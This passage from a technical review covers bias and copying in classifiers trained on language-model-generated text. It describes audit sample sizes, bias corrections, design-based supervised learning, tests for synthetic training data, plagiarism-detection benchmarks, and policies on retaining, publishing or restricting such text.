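where $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ are the two error rates. With $z_\alpha = 1.96$ for 95% confidence and $z_\beta = 0.84$ for an 80% chance of detecting the gap, error rates of 10% and 15% require about 680 harmless texts per group.

Using a cautious method, Ethayarajh (2020) calculates in *Is Your Classifier Actually Biased?* that an auditor would need 11,903 examples to be 95% confident that a 5-point difference in accuracy is real. The number is so high because the method uses a bound that does not rely on a normal approximation, and assumes the largest possible variance. WinoBias, then the largest test set for gender bias of the kind Ethayarajh considered, has 3,160 examples. By the same method, that is enough to detect only differences of at least 9.75 points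 with the same confidence.

These calculations allow only for chance in the selection of test texts, not for the differences between training runs that Lu and Smith found. Checking many groups also produces false alarms. With 20 comparisons at the usual 5% significance level, about one will look significant even if the classifier treats every group equally.

Unlabelled text can make an audit more precise. In *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference*, Gao and Gronsbell (2025) use a small labelled set to learn, within each group, how the true label relates to the classifier's score and other known facts. They then estimate the missing labels in a much larger set and calculate error rates from them. This roughly halved the variance in two medical audits, which used health records and medical images. The same gain here would narrow the interval to about 5 ± 4.6 points, just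 enough to exclude zero. The gain for text may differ, and the labelled examples have to be a random sample of the larger set.

### The three corrections in the bias inheritance study

Li and colleagues, who found that generated biographies lowered a model's accuracy on women's biographies, also tested three ways to prevent such harm.

The simplest correction was a warning. Li and colleagues put a sentence such as "The following text may contain bias" before each generated example, hoping that the model would treat the example with caution. On women's biographies this worked best overall, but it did less well when generated text made up only 5% of the training set and came from prompts comparing a man and a woman. They suggest that the warning may have drawn attention to the contrast and made the bias worse. The warning helped with salary recommendations for several kinds of prompt, but on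 hiring it gave only a modest improvement, at the 5% share. It was also weaker on cultural bias, which may have been harder for the model to recognize.

A warning seems less promising for a BERT-type classifier, which has not learned to follow instructions. The warning could still mark which examples are synthetic, so that the classifier learns to treat them differently. But if all the training examples are synthetic, they all have the same mark, and it provides no information.

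Masking hides sensitive words. Li and colleagues replaced names and words such as "Arabic" with a placeholder, and "he" and "she" with "they". Masking had its clearest effect on the cultural classification tasks when only 5% of the training set was generated. It was the weakest of the three corrections on women's biographies, partly because bias also lies in details that masking leaves in place, such as the achievements a biography mentions. Masking can also remove information that the classifier needs. For example, a hate-speech filter often needs to detect whether a comment is about a group of people.

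The third correction adds a term to the training loss that penalizes differences between generated and real text:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = \left(\mathbb{E}_{P_o}[\phi(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}_{P_a}[\phi(x,y)]\right)^2.$$

Here $P_o$ is the distribution of original examples, $P_a$ is the distribution of generated examples, and $\phi(x,y)$ is the model's embedding of a text and its answer. Training pulls the average embeddings of the two distributions together. This worked best on salaries and hiring and also helped on women's biographies, especially with prompts that compared two people. It did little when the generated and real texts already had similar embeddings, as in some of the cultural experiments. With some kinds of prompt and a 50% share of generated text, the corrected model still did slightly worse on the recommendation tasks than a model trained without generated text.

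The alignment term needs real examples, so a developer who has none cannot use it. It also compares only averages, which can match even if a group's name is spread differently between the categories.

The evidence for all three corrections is modest (p = 0.036 for the warning, 0.049 for masking and 0.022 for the alignment term) and far weaker than the evidence for the original harm. With GPT-4o-mini, where generated text had shifted recommendations against men, Li and colleagues tried only the warning and masking. Masking raised men's recommended salaries and their share of hires, but a gap between men and women remained. The researchers did not test any of the corrections on a small encoder.

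### Swapped examples and filters

Another correction is to add a copy of each example with the group changed and the label kept the same. Kattamuri, Vats and colleagues (2025), in *Equilibrium Dynamics and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Synthetically Generated Data*, compared this with filtering out stereotyped text. They started with 50 instructions, such as a request to describe a nurse's responsibilities, and had a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model write five new ones from each. They then did the same with each round's new instructions, producing 6,250 in the third and last round. To measure bias, they trained a logistic regression on the instructions' embeddings to predict whether each instruction was associated with men or women. The bias score is the difference between the two predicted probabilities.

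| Bias level of the first instructions | No correction | Gender-swapped copies | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.424 | 0.005 | 0.241 |
| 0.3 | 0.140 | 0.009 | 0.278 |
| 0.6 | 0.057 | 0.039 | 0.057 |

Adding swapped copies to the dataset reduced the average score by 91%. The extra data was not the reason for the improvement, because adding neutral instructions to reach the same dataset size did not reduce the average. The filter helped in one case, did harm in another and made no difference in the third.

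Without a correction, the instructions that started with the least bias led to the most biased classifier. The swapped dataset looked more biased than the others on an embedding-based measure. A low bias score for a dataset is therefore weak evidence that a classifier trained on it will be fair.

The 91% figure probably overstates the practical benefit, because equal numbers of male and female examples push this score toward zero almost automatically, and the researchers did not compare error rates on real documents. *LLM-Guided Synthetic Augmentation (LGSA) for Mitigating Bias in AI Systems* (Nallapuneni, 2025) reports a result closer to ordinary use, in which swapping cut a classifier's gender gap from 7.2% to 0.7% and lowered its accuracy from 96.7% to 95.6%.

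A correction can also improve one measure of fairness without improving another. *In-Context Bias Propagation in LLM-Based Tabular Data Generation* (2025) tested corrections on synthetic tables rather than text. Some reduced the difference in how often a classifier gave each group a positive prediction, but the gaps in error rates between groups stayed large or grew. Developers should therefore choose the measure that matters for their use before trying corrections, and check the result on that measure.

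### Adding human data

Ashok and May (2024), in *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, tested how much human-written training data a developer can replace with synthetic data. They used eight datasets for checking claims against a text or answering questions about one. They trained Llama-3-8B on mixtures of human-written examples and examples written by GPT-3.5, keeping the total size the same.

On almost all the datasets, replacing up to 90% of the human examples with synthetic ones lowered performance only slightly, but replacing the last 10% lowered it sharply. Training sets of 5,000 examples gave reliably better results when 125 of the examples were human than when all were synthetic.

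The researchers also estimated how many extra synthetic examples would match the benefit of 200 human ones. The median estimate for WANLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, was 16,905, or about 85 synthetic examples per human one. For the fact-checking dataset FEVER, it was only 237, or little more than one per human example.

Ashok and May measured accuracy and, for the questions, how closely the answers' wording matched the reference answers. They did not compare errors between groups, so their results do not show that a little human data makes a model fairer. If 2% of real texts mention a certain group, a random sample of 125 will contain about two or three such texts. Adding that sample could improve overall accuracy and still teach the model almost nothing about the group.

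In the bias inheritance study, accuracy on women's biographies fell even when 95% of the training set was real, so adding human examples may not reduce the gap between groups. They are more likely to help if the developer collects them for the groups and categories where the audit found errors.

### Correcting estimates with expert labels

Researchers often care less about individual labels than about overall figures, such as the share of hateful posts on each of two platforms. *Knowledge Distillation in Automated Annotation* (2024) warns that training a classifier on GPT-4's labels will not remove the bias in those labels. Researchers can correct the estimate without changing the classifier by using a random sample of documents that experts have labelled.

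Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, call their method *design-based supervised learning* (DSL). It replaces each document's label with

$$\tilde{Y}_i = \hat{g}(Q_i, X_i) + \frac{R_i}{\pi_i}\left(Y_i - \hat{g}(Q_i, X_i)\right).$$

- $Q_i$ is the classifier's output and $X_i$ is other information about the document, such as its platform.
- $\hat{g}$ is a model that predicts the expert's label from $Q_i$ and $X_i$. For each document, the researchers use a version of $\hat{g}$ that was not fitted to that document.
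- $Y_i$ is the expert's label. $R_i$ is 1 if an expert labelled the document and 0 otherwise.
- $\pi_i$ is the probability that the researcher chose the document for an expert to label.

Suppose experts label 100 posts chosen at random from 10,000, so $\pi_i = 0.01$. The predictions imply that 30% of all the posts are hateful, but in the sample the experts' labels average 8 percentage points lower than the predictions, so the corrected estimate is 22%. Each sampled post represents 100 posts, so its correction is multiplied by 100. If a sampled post has a prediction of 0.3 and an expert labels it hateful, its $\tilde{Y}_i$ is $0.3 + 100 \times 0.7 = 70.3$. A single value like this is not meaningful by itself, but averages and regressions based on these values are.

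The correction works because $R_i/\pi_i$ averages 1 over repeated samples, so the predictions cancel out and leave the experts' labels. This holds however biased the classifier is, even against one group. A worse classifier only makes the estimate less precise.

The correction is needed even when labels are highly accurate. In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, labels that were 90% accurate gave 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value only 40% of the time. In a test on toxic text labeled by a large language model, the uncorrected estimate of the toxic share was off by 34.8 percentage points. With 100 expert labels, design-based supervised learning (DSL) removed nearly all of this bias, and its intervals contained the true value 94.8% of the time.

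In that case, DSL was hardly more precise than using the 100 expert labels alone, because the model's labels were only 56.6% accurate. On misinformation, where the model's labels were 77.6% accurate, DSL cut the typical error from 5.0 to 4.3 points, about as much as 35 more expert labels would.

The number of expert labels matters more in complex analyses. In *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates*, Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues (2025) used DSL to estimate regressions with five parameters and found that it became unstable with fewer than 200 expert labels. DSL usually came closer to the result from labelling everything by hand than a rival method, prediction-powered inference, did. But on one of the four datasets, it did worse than the expert labels alone. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) reports that corrections of this kind produced fewer false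 findings but missed more real effects.

*Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) extends design-based supervised learning to projects in which ordinary annotators label a sample and an expert reviews a random part of it. The expert's decisions are used to correct the annotators' labels, which are then used to correct the classifier's. In simulations and a test based on Wikipedia comments, this reduced the error by 10–17% compared with using only the expert's labels, provided the annotators' labels contained useful information.

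A researcher with Halterman's populism classifier could use DSL to compare parties by having experts label a few hundred randomly chosen manifesto sentences. If a party is small, the researcher can sample its sentences more heavily, as long as every sentence has a known chance of selection above zero. DSL does not change individual classifications, so it does not help a user whose harmless post a filter has removed. It also assumes that the researcher can sample from all the documents in the analysis, so it does not cover new kinds of text that arrive later.

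### Testing whether a classifier was trained on synthetic text

Someone who buys a classifier, or only uses it through a website, can still swap group names in the input and measure error rates. But they cannot count how often each group appears in the training text, and may not know whether any of that text was synthetic. *Synthetic Artifact Auditing* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, USENIX Security 2025) introduces a way to find out.

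Synthetic examples tend to be clear cases of their category, and a classifier trained on them becomes unusually confident about similar text. The method relies on this difference in confidence. An auditor who can only send in texts and read the scores can apply it as follows.

1. The auditor collects real texts for the same task and has a large model write synthetic ones.
2. The auditor trains 20 *reference classifiers*, half of them only on real text and half on synthetic text or a mixture.
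3. The auditor runs 200 new synthetic texts through each reference classifier and finds the threshold $\tau$ that best separates the two halves.
4. The auditor runs the same texts through the unknown classifier $C$ and concludes that it was trained on synthetic text if its average confidence in the correct labels is above the threshold:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} C(x_i)_{y_i} > \tau.$$

The auditor can instead use real texts in steps 3 and 4 and measure how uncertain the classifier is about them. An auditor with full access to the classifier's weights can run a stronger test. The auditor trains 100 reference classifiers and uses them to optimize five artificial inputs, which are lists of numbers rather than readable sentences. The auditor also uses them to optimize a small network that recognizes, from a classifier's responses to these inputs, whether it was trained on synthetic text.

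Wu and colleagues tested BERT and DistilBERT classifiers for film reviews, news topics and spam, using synthetic text from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Mistral and ChatGLM3. Half of the classifiers in each test were trained only on real text, so guessing whether a classifier had been trained on synthetic text would be right 50% of the time.

| Training data of the synthetic classifiers | Test with synthetic texts | Test with real texts | Test with optimized inputs |
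|---|---|---|---|
| Only synthetic text, from one generator | 88.2% | 93.2% | 98.9% |
| 10–100% synthetic text, from one generator | 86.8% | 67.5% | 96.2% |

When the training data mixed real text with text from all four generators, the test with optimized inputs was right 89.2% of the time, and the test with real texts was right 66.3% of the time. So synthetic test texts are the better choice for someone without access to the weights. Training the 20 reference classifiers cost less than $2 per task, and training the 100 for the stronger test cost $7 to $9.

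The tests usually worked about as well when the auditor used a different generator than the developer did. The stronger test could also identify which of the four generators had supplied the text, with 94.5% accuracy for film-review classifiers trained only on synthetic text. This ability could interest a provider that suspects a customer of breaking its rules on training. All four generators are now old, and newer ones may leave different traces.

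A buyer can use the test to check a vendor's claim that a classifier was trained only on real documents. The result is not proof, especially if few of the classifiers in question were trained on synthetic text. If 10% of them were, and the test is right 86.8% of the time for both kinds, then only about 42% of the classifiers it identifies as trained on synthetic text actually were. The test also does not measure bias or copying, so the buyer still needs to compare error rates.

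## Plagiarism checks and limits on use, and how well they work

A buyer who learns that a vendor trained a classifier on synthetic text still does not know whether the generator copied any of that text. Finding out requires comparing the text with existing works, typically in five steps.

1. A program strips capitals and punctuation from each synthetic text and splits it into overlapping word sequences, for example of five words each.
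2. It looks up every sequence in an index, which lists the sequences in a collection of existing works and where each one occurs.
3. Where neighbouring sequences match the same work, it joins them into one longer match.
4. It reports the matches above a set length, such as 50 tokens.
5. A second method, usually based on embeddings, looks for passages that have a similar meaning but use different words.

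### Matching word sequences

Take two invented sentences:

- "The old ferry left the harbour before dawn with nobody on board."
- "The old ferry left the harbour before noon with nobody on board."

Each has 12 words and therefore eight five-word sequences. Five of the eight contain the word that differs, so the sentences share only three: "the old ferry left the", "old ferry left the harbour" and "ferry left the harbour before". The *Jaccard similarity* of two sets $A$ and $B$ is the number of items they share divided by the number of different items in both together:

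$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|} = \frac{3}{8+8-3} \approx 0.23.$$

Changing one of the 12 words lowers the similarity from 1 to 0.23 when the check compares five-word sequences. The similarity would be 0.54 with three-word sequences and 0 with 11-word sequences. Shorter sequences are less affected by small changes but produce more coincidental matches. A full paraphrase, such as "Before sunrise the empty boat had already sailed", shares no five-word sequence with either sentence.

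Jaccard similarity suits texts of about equal length. If a generator copies the first sentence of a 100,000-word novel into a 150-word story, the two works share eight sequences out of roughly 100,000, so their similarity is only about 0.00008. To find such copying, it is more useful to measure the length of the longest match, or to use a measure like the overlap rate, which is how much of the generated text lies in long matches.

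### Finding paraphrases

In 2025, PAN, a workshop series on text forensics, ran a competition on detecting paraphrased copying (Greiner-Petter, Fröbe and colleagues, *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2025*, 2025). The organizers took pairs of related scientific papers and replaced some paragraphs in one paper with machine-paraphrased paragraphs from the other, using language models to do the paraphrasing. The competing programs received both papers and had to mark the borrowed paragraphs.

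An older method that matches word sequences found only 5–8% of the borrowed text, depending on how much weight long passages received. The best method computed an embedding of every paragraph and looked for pairs with similar embeddings. It found 82–83% of the borrowed text, but only 45–58% of the text it marked was borrowed.

One team first discarded sentence pairs with few words in common, then ran a trained classifier on the rest. This method found only 10–12% of the borrowed text. A developer should therefore run the paraphrase search on the whole dataset, not only on passages that word matching has flagged.

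Some of the papers also contained paragraphs that a model had reworded without borrowing anything. Two of the embedding methods flagged a larger share of these paragraphs than of the borrowed ones. The method that used Llama's embeddings flagged them at twice the rate of the borrowed ones.

*Beyond Representational Similarity* (2026) takes a different approach. A language model scores the suspicious text $P$ alone, and then again with the candidate source $S$ placed before it. In its simplest form, the comparison is

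$$\text{gain} = \log p(P \mid S) - \log p(P).$$

If $P$ borrows from $S$, the words in $P$ should be much easier to predict given $S$. The score depends on wording as well as topic, but the method requires first searching for a candidate source.

### Checks against a known source

*Project Alexandria* (Schuhmann, Rabby and colleagues, 2025) proposes using language models to separate the facts in scientific papers from their copyrighted wording. A model turns each paragraph into a "Knowledge Unit", a structured list of entities, attributes and relationships. The researchers checked how much wording survived by comparing the units with the original abstracts, using Jaccard similarity and an open-source plagiarism detector. They also had Gemini 1.5 Pro try to rebuild the abstracts from the units.

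| Text compared with the original abstract | Model that wrote the units | 5-word similarity | 11-word similarity | Detector score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge Units | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.009 | 0.001 | 2.7% |
| Knowledge Units | Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 0.028 | 0.005 | 5.9% |
| Rebuilt abstracts | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.022 | 0.002 | 3.8% |
| Rebuilt abstracts | Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 0.142 | 0.098 | 17.8% |

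The detector's documentation treats scores below 20% as negligible, and all these averages are below that. However, rebuilding the abstracts from Qwen's units raised the 11-word similarity about twentyfold. The units' low scores are probably partly due to their format, because a list of short fields has few runs of 11 words. The researchers read the passages with the most overlap and found mainly filler phrases common in scientific writing.

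Schuhmann and colleagues also show why a high embedding score does not establish copying. On a scale where identical texts score 1, an abstract with its words in random order scored 0.89 against the original, a Knowledge Unit scored 0.82, and an unrelated abstract scored 0.47. The embedding mostly captured subject matter, but copyright protects wording, not facts. A high score is therefore a reason for a person to read the two passages side by side.

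An earlier comparison, *PlagBench* (Lee, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024), tested language models and plagiarism checkers on 810 pairs of texts. In half of the pairs, the second text copied, paraphrased or summarized the first. In the other half, a language model had written a new text on the same topic. The checkers included two commercial products, GPTZero and Prepostseo, and an academic detector from *Do Language Models Plagiarize?* (2022).

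| Checker | Exact copies | Paraphrases | Summaries | New texts correctly cleared | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero | 37% | 3% | 1% | 100% | 56.9% |
| Prepostseo | 52% | 14% | 4% | 96% | 60.2% |
| Academic detector | 82% | 84% | 85% | 80% | 82.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 99% | 94% | 16% | 90% | 80.1% |

A checker that never flagged anything would have scored 50%. The commercial checkers missed about half or more of the word-for-word copies, which should be the easiest to catch. Lee and colleagues suggest that these tools may have failed to find the originals on the internet, whereas GPT-4 Turbo had both texts in its prompt. But GPT-4 Turbo had a harder task than the other three, because it had to name the type of copying. Most of the language models' errors on summaries came from calling them paraphrases, so GPT-4 Turbo's score of 16% on summaries does not mean that it missed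 the other 84%. The versions tested date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may do much better.

The academic detector wrongly flagged about 20% of the new texts. A university could not accept that rate, but a developer can delete a flagged example and generate another for almost nothing. The trouble comes when the detector follows a search. If the search returns ten candidate sources for each text, and the detector has an independent 20% chance of a false alarm on each, then it will flag

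$$1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 89\%$$

of the clean texts. A detector for this purpose needs a far lower error rate than one that compares a single pair.

Deleting flagged texts can change the balance of categories in the dataset. A category with more formulaic writing will lose more examples, so the developer should count deletions by category and replace the deleted texts.

### Searching for an unknown source

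Nobody tells the developer which works a generator may have copied. PAN's 2026 competition came closer to this situation. In *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2026*, Greiner-Petter, Wu and colleagues (2026) had four open models write 200 scientific papers, each combining two to four real ones. Teams had to find the real papers among 100,000 articles.

| Method | Sources found in the top 10 results | In the top 100 |
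|---|---|---|
| Best team | 85.4% | 96.3% |
| Keyword search | 57.7% | 78.2% |
| Embeddings | 44.5% | 72.6% |
| Matching numbers | 17.0% | 22.0% |

The keyword search used BM25, a standard method that ranks articles by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. It beat the embedding model that had done best in 2025. Greiner-Petter and colleagues think it won because physics and computer science papers contain many specialized terms, which often survive heavy paraphrasing. The results of the two competitions therefore support using keywords to find a source in a large collection and embeddings to locate the borrowed paragraphs once the source is known.

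The best team combined both methods. It searched for each sentence of a suspicious paper separately and added up the results. Single sentences worked better as queries than longer passages, which is encouraging for synthetic training text because it often consists of single sentences. But an invented customer complaint has few rare words and offers far less text to combine evidence from than a paper with hundreds of sentences.

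Several conditions made the task easier than a real check. The generators had the source papers in their prompts, and every source was in the collection. The organizers also used other language models to select papers that still contained recoverable traces of their sources. On 543 papers that skipped this selection, keyword search found 55.0% of the sources in its top 10, and the best program tested found 79.7%. (The winning team's program was not part of this second test.)

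The results also don't show how often these methods raise false alarms. Bevendorff, Fröbe and colleagues (2026) had planned for programs to recognize when a paper had no source in the collection, but the results published in *Overview of PAN 2026* cover only papers written from known sources.

### What a clean result covers

A plagiarism check can find a copied passage only if its index contains the original. Books and articles behind paywalls are especially likely to be missing from an index of the public web. Suppose that 100 synthetic texts each contain a copied passage, that the index contains 60% of the originals, and that the check catches 90% of the copies whose originals are indexed. It will find 54 copies and miss 46. Classifier developers cannot do this calculation for a real dataset because the makers of commercial generators do not disclose their training data.

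*Do Language Models Plagiarize?* avoided this problem by comparing text from GPT-2 with the model's training text. For *SHIELD*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2024) had no access to the models' training data, so they used well-known works, including bestselling books and the lyrics of the most-streamed songs. A developer can easily add such works to an index. Famous works are probably the ones a generator has memorized best, but an index of them would miss a paragraph copied from an obscure blog.

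Researchers often adapt a language model on a known set of texts, which they can index completely. Halterman, for example, adapted GPT-2 on about 20,000 tweets. Searching the output for those tweets would catch any exact copying from them, but not copying from GPT-2's original training text.

Similarity scores are not legal tests, as Schuhmann and colleagues note about their own measures. A 1,000-character match with a Victorian novel may be harmless, while an 11-word extract from a newer work can be protected in the EU. A match can also be lawful in one country but not in another. *SHIELD*, for example, includes 20 bestselling books that are protected only in some countries. A check that reports only a percentage cannot account for these differences. A useful report gives the matching passage, its source and the source's copyright status in the countries where the developer will use the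 text.

### Using synthetic text only for fine-tuning

One possible safeguard is to allow synthetic text for fine-tuning an existing model but not for *pretraining*, the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns general patterns from a very large collection of text. Nobody seems to have published an argument for exactly this rule. Halterman comes close by advising researchers to use synthetic text only for training a model, but he does not set a separate rule for pretraining.

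*LLMs vs Established Text Augmentation Techniques for Classification* (2024) acknowledges that generated data can introduce biases, but says its dataset is too small to be used in any major machine learning project to which those biases could transfer.

A small classifier needs little training data. In the bias inheritance study, as few as 180 generated biographies were enough to lower a large model's accuracy on women's biographies. *Enhancing Low-Resource LLMs Classification with PEFT and Synthetic Data* (2024) uses one language model both to write the training examples and to filter them. The researchers caution that this exposes the classifier to the model's biases and may reinforce them. They recommend listing the biases that matter for the application and checking the generated data for each one.

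Using synthetic text only for fine-tuning does not reduce bias in the classifier trained on it. It can keep that bias out of pretrained models, and so out of the many other models people build on them. It also prevents a loop in which each new generator is trained on text from the previous one.

The rule is more effective against copying. A generator pretrained on copied passages may later reproduce them for anyone who uses it, while a classifier fine-tuned on the same passages outputs only labels. But this protection depends on the kind of model rather than the stage of training. Singh's experiments with GPT-2 showed that fine-tuning a generator on 10,000 examples can produce a great deal of memorization. A more precise rule would allow synthetic text only for models that cannot output text.

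Even under this rule, copied passages remain in the developer's files, and saving them may already have infringed copyright. Following the rule also does not guarantee compliance with OpenAI's terms, because their exception for classifiers depends on whether the customer supplies the classifier to others.

### Discarding the text after training

Halterman advises researchers to discard synthetic text after training. This has no drawbacks if it only means leaving the text out of their analysis, but deleting the files is a more serious step.

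Deleting the dataset ends the storage of any copied passages and removes the risk that someone will later publish it or train a generator on it. German law has an exception for text and data mining, and as Schuhmann and colleagues describe it, people who copy works for this purpose must delete the copies once they have extracted the information they need. It is uncertain whether the exception covers passages in a generator's output. Deletion also does not undo copying the developer has already done, or change the classifier's weights.

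Deleting the training text has only drawbacks for addressing bias, because the classifier keeps whatever skew it learned and an auditor can no longer count how often each group appears in each category. If an audit of the classifier's errors finds a problem, the developer cannot inspect the examples that may have caused it, or correct them and retrain. Running the same prompts again would not recreate those examples.

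The developer also loses evidence about copying, and cannot later check the dataset against a better index or tell an author who asks whether it contained a particular passage. Membership tests on the classifier are a poor substitute because they may misidentify other synthetic text as training data.

A developer can reduce these losses by running the bias counts and the plagiarism check before deleting anything, and by keeping the results with the prompts, the generator's version and the sampling settings. The developer could also keep a *hash* (a short number computed from the words) of every five-word sequence. Schuhmann and colleagues store similar fingerprints of the source sentences with their Knowledge Units. Hashes would let an auditor test later whether a given passage was in the dataset, without the developer having to keep a readable copy. But the auditor could not use them to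 find out how the text portrayed a group, because that would require guessing the wording in advance.

Keeping the full text in a restricted archive preserves much more evidence. For a classifier used to make decisions about people, archiving seems better if the plagiarism check found little and the developer has removed the matches. Deletion makes more sense for a dataset full of long matches, which the developer should not have used for training.

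### Not publishing the text or treating it as evidence

Keeping synthetic text private does more to reduce the spread of copied passages than any other restriction on its use. It also keeps other developers from training on the same skewed examples. However, it does not make the classifier less biased, and it prevents outsiders from checking the text for bias.

In his preprint, Halterman argues for publishing synthetic text because researchers often cannot share real text. Twitter's rules, for example, allowed them to share only the identification numbers of tweets, so others had to download the tweets again. Users had usually deleted fewer than 5% of them by then, but the figure reached 33% for tweets about Brexit. A labelled set of synthetic tweets has no such gaps. The argument is strong only for synthetic text that has passed a thorough check.

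Halterman's rule against treating synthetic text as evidence also applies to recent proposals to replace survey respondents with language models. A researcher could use Halterman's classifier to count populist sentences in real manifestos, but counting them in generated manifestos would only show how the generator writes. The rule prevents readers from mistaking the generator's stereotypes for facts, but it doesn't address the separate problems of bias and copying in the classifier.

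He recommends attaching a disclaimer to synthetic text whenever anyone saves it, to keep it distinct from other text, and removing the disclaimer only just before training. If it were left in and most of the synthetic examples in a mixed dataset belonged to one category, the disclaimer would predict the label.

### Generators trained on open text

Halterman suggested using generators trained only on public domain text. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) has since made a broader version of this idea practical by providing eight terabytes of public domain and openly licensed text from 30 sources, including research papers, code, books, encyclopedias and transcripts. The researchers trained two 7-billion-parameter models, called Comma, on this collection. They report that both are competitive with models trained on unlicensed text using similar amounts of computation, such as the 7-billion-parameter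 versions of Llama 1 and Llama 2.

Those Llama models date from 2023 and are far weaker than current commercial generators. This weakness may not matter for many classifiers, since Halterman got useful training examples from GPT-2. It is more likely to matter for subtle categories such as sarcasm, or for text in many languages. Prompting also fails when the task lies outside a generator's training data, so a model trained mainly on papers, code and books might produce poor examples of online abuse.

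Barmina and colleagues found that models trained largely on openly licensed text still copy long passages. These passages come from works that people may reuse, but often on conditions such as naming the author, and a training set full of uncredited passages could break those conditions. People also sometimes upload works under licences they had no right to grant, and a book in the public domain in the United States may be protected in Britain.

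The larger advantage is that the training data are public. A developer can search all of them, so trusting a clean result doesn't require guessing what the generator learned from. If there is a match, the developer can look up its source and licence. This works only if any text used to fine-tune the generator, such as a commercial model's answers, is also public.

Openly licensed and public domain text can still be biased. Public domain books are mostly old and may describe women and minorities in ways few publishers would accept today, while research papers and code cover only some parts of life. A developer can search the public training data for these skews, but still has to audit the generator's output and the classifier's errors on real documents.
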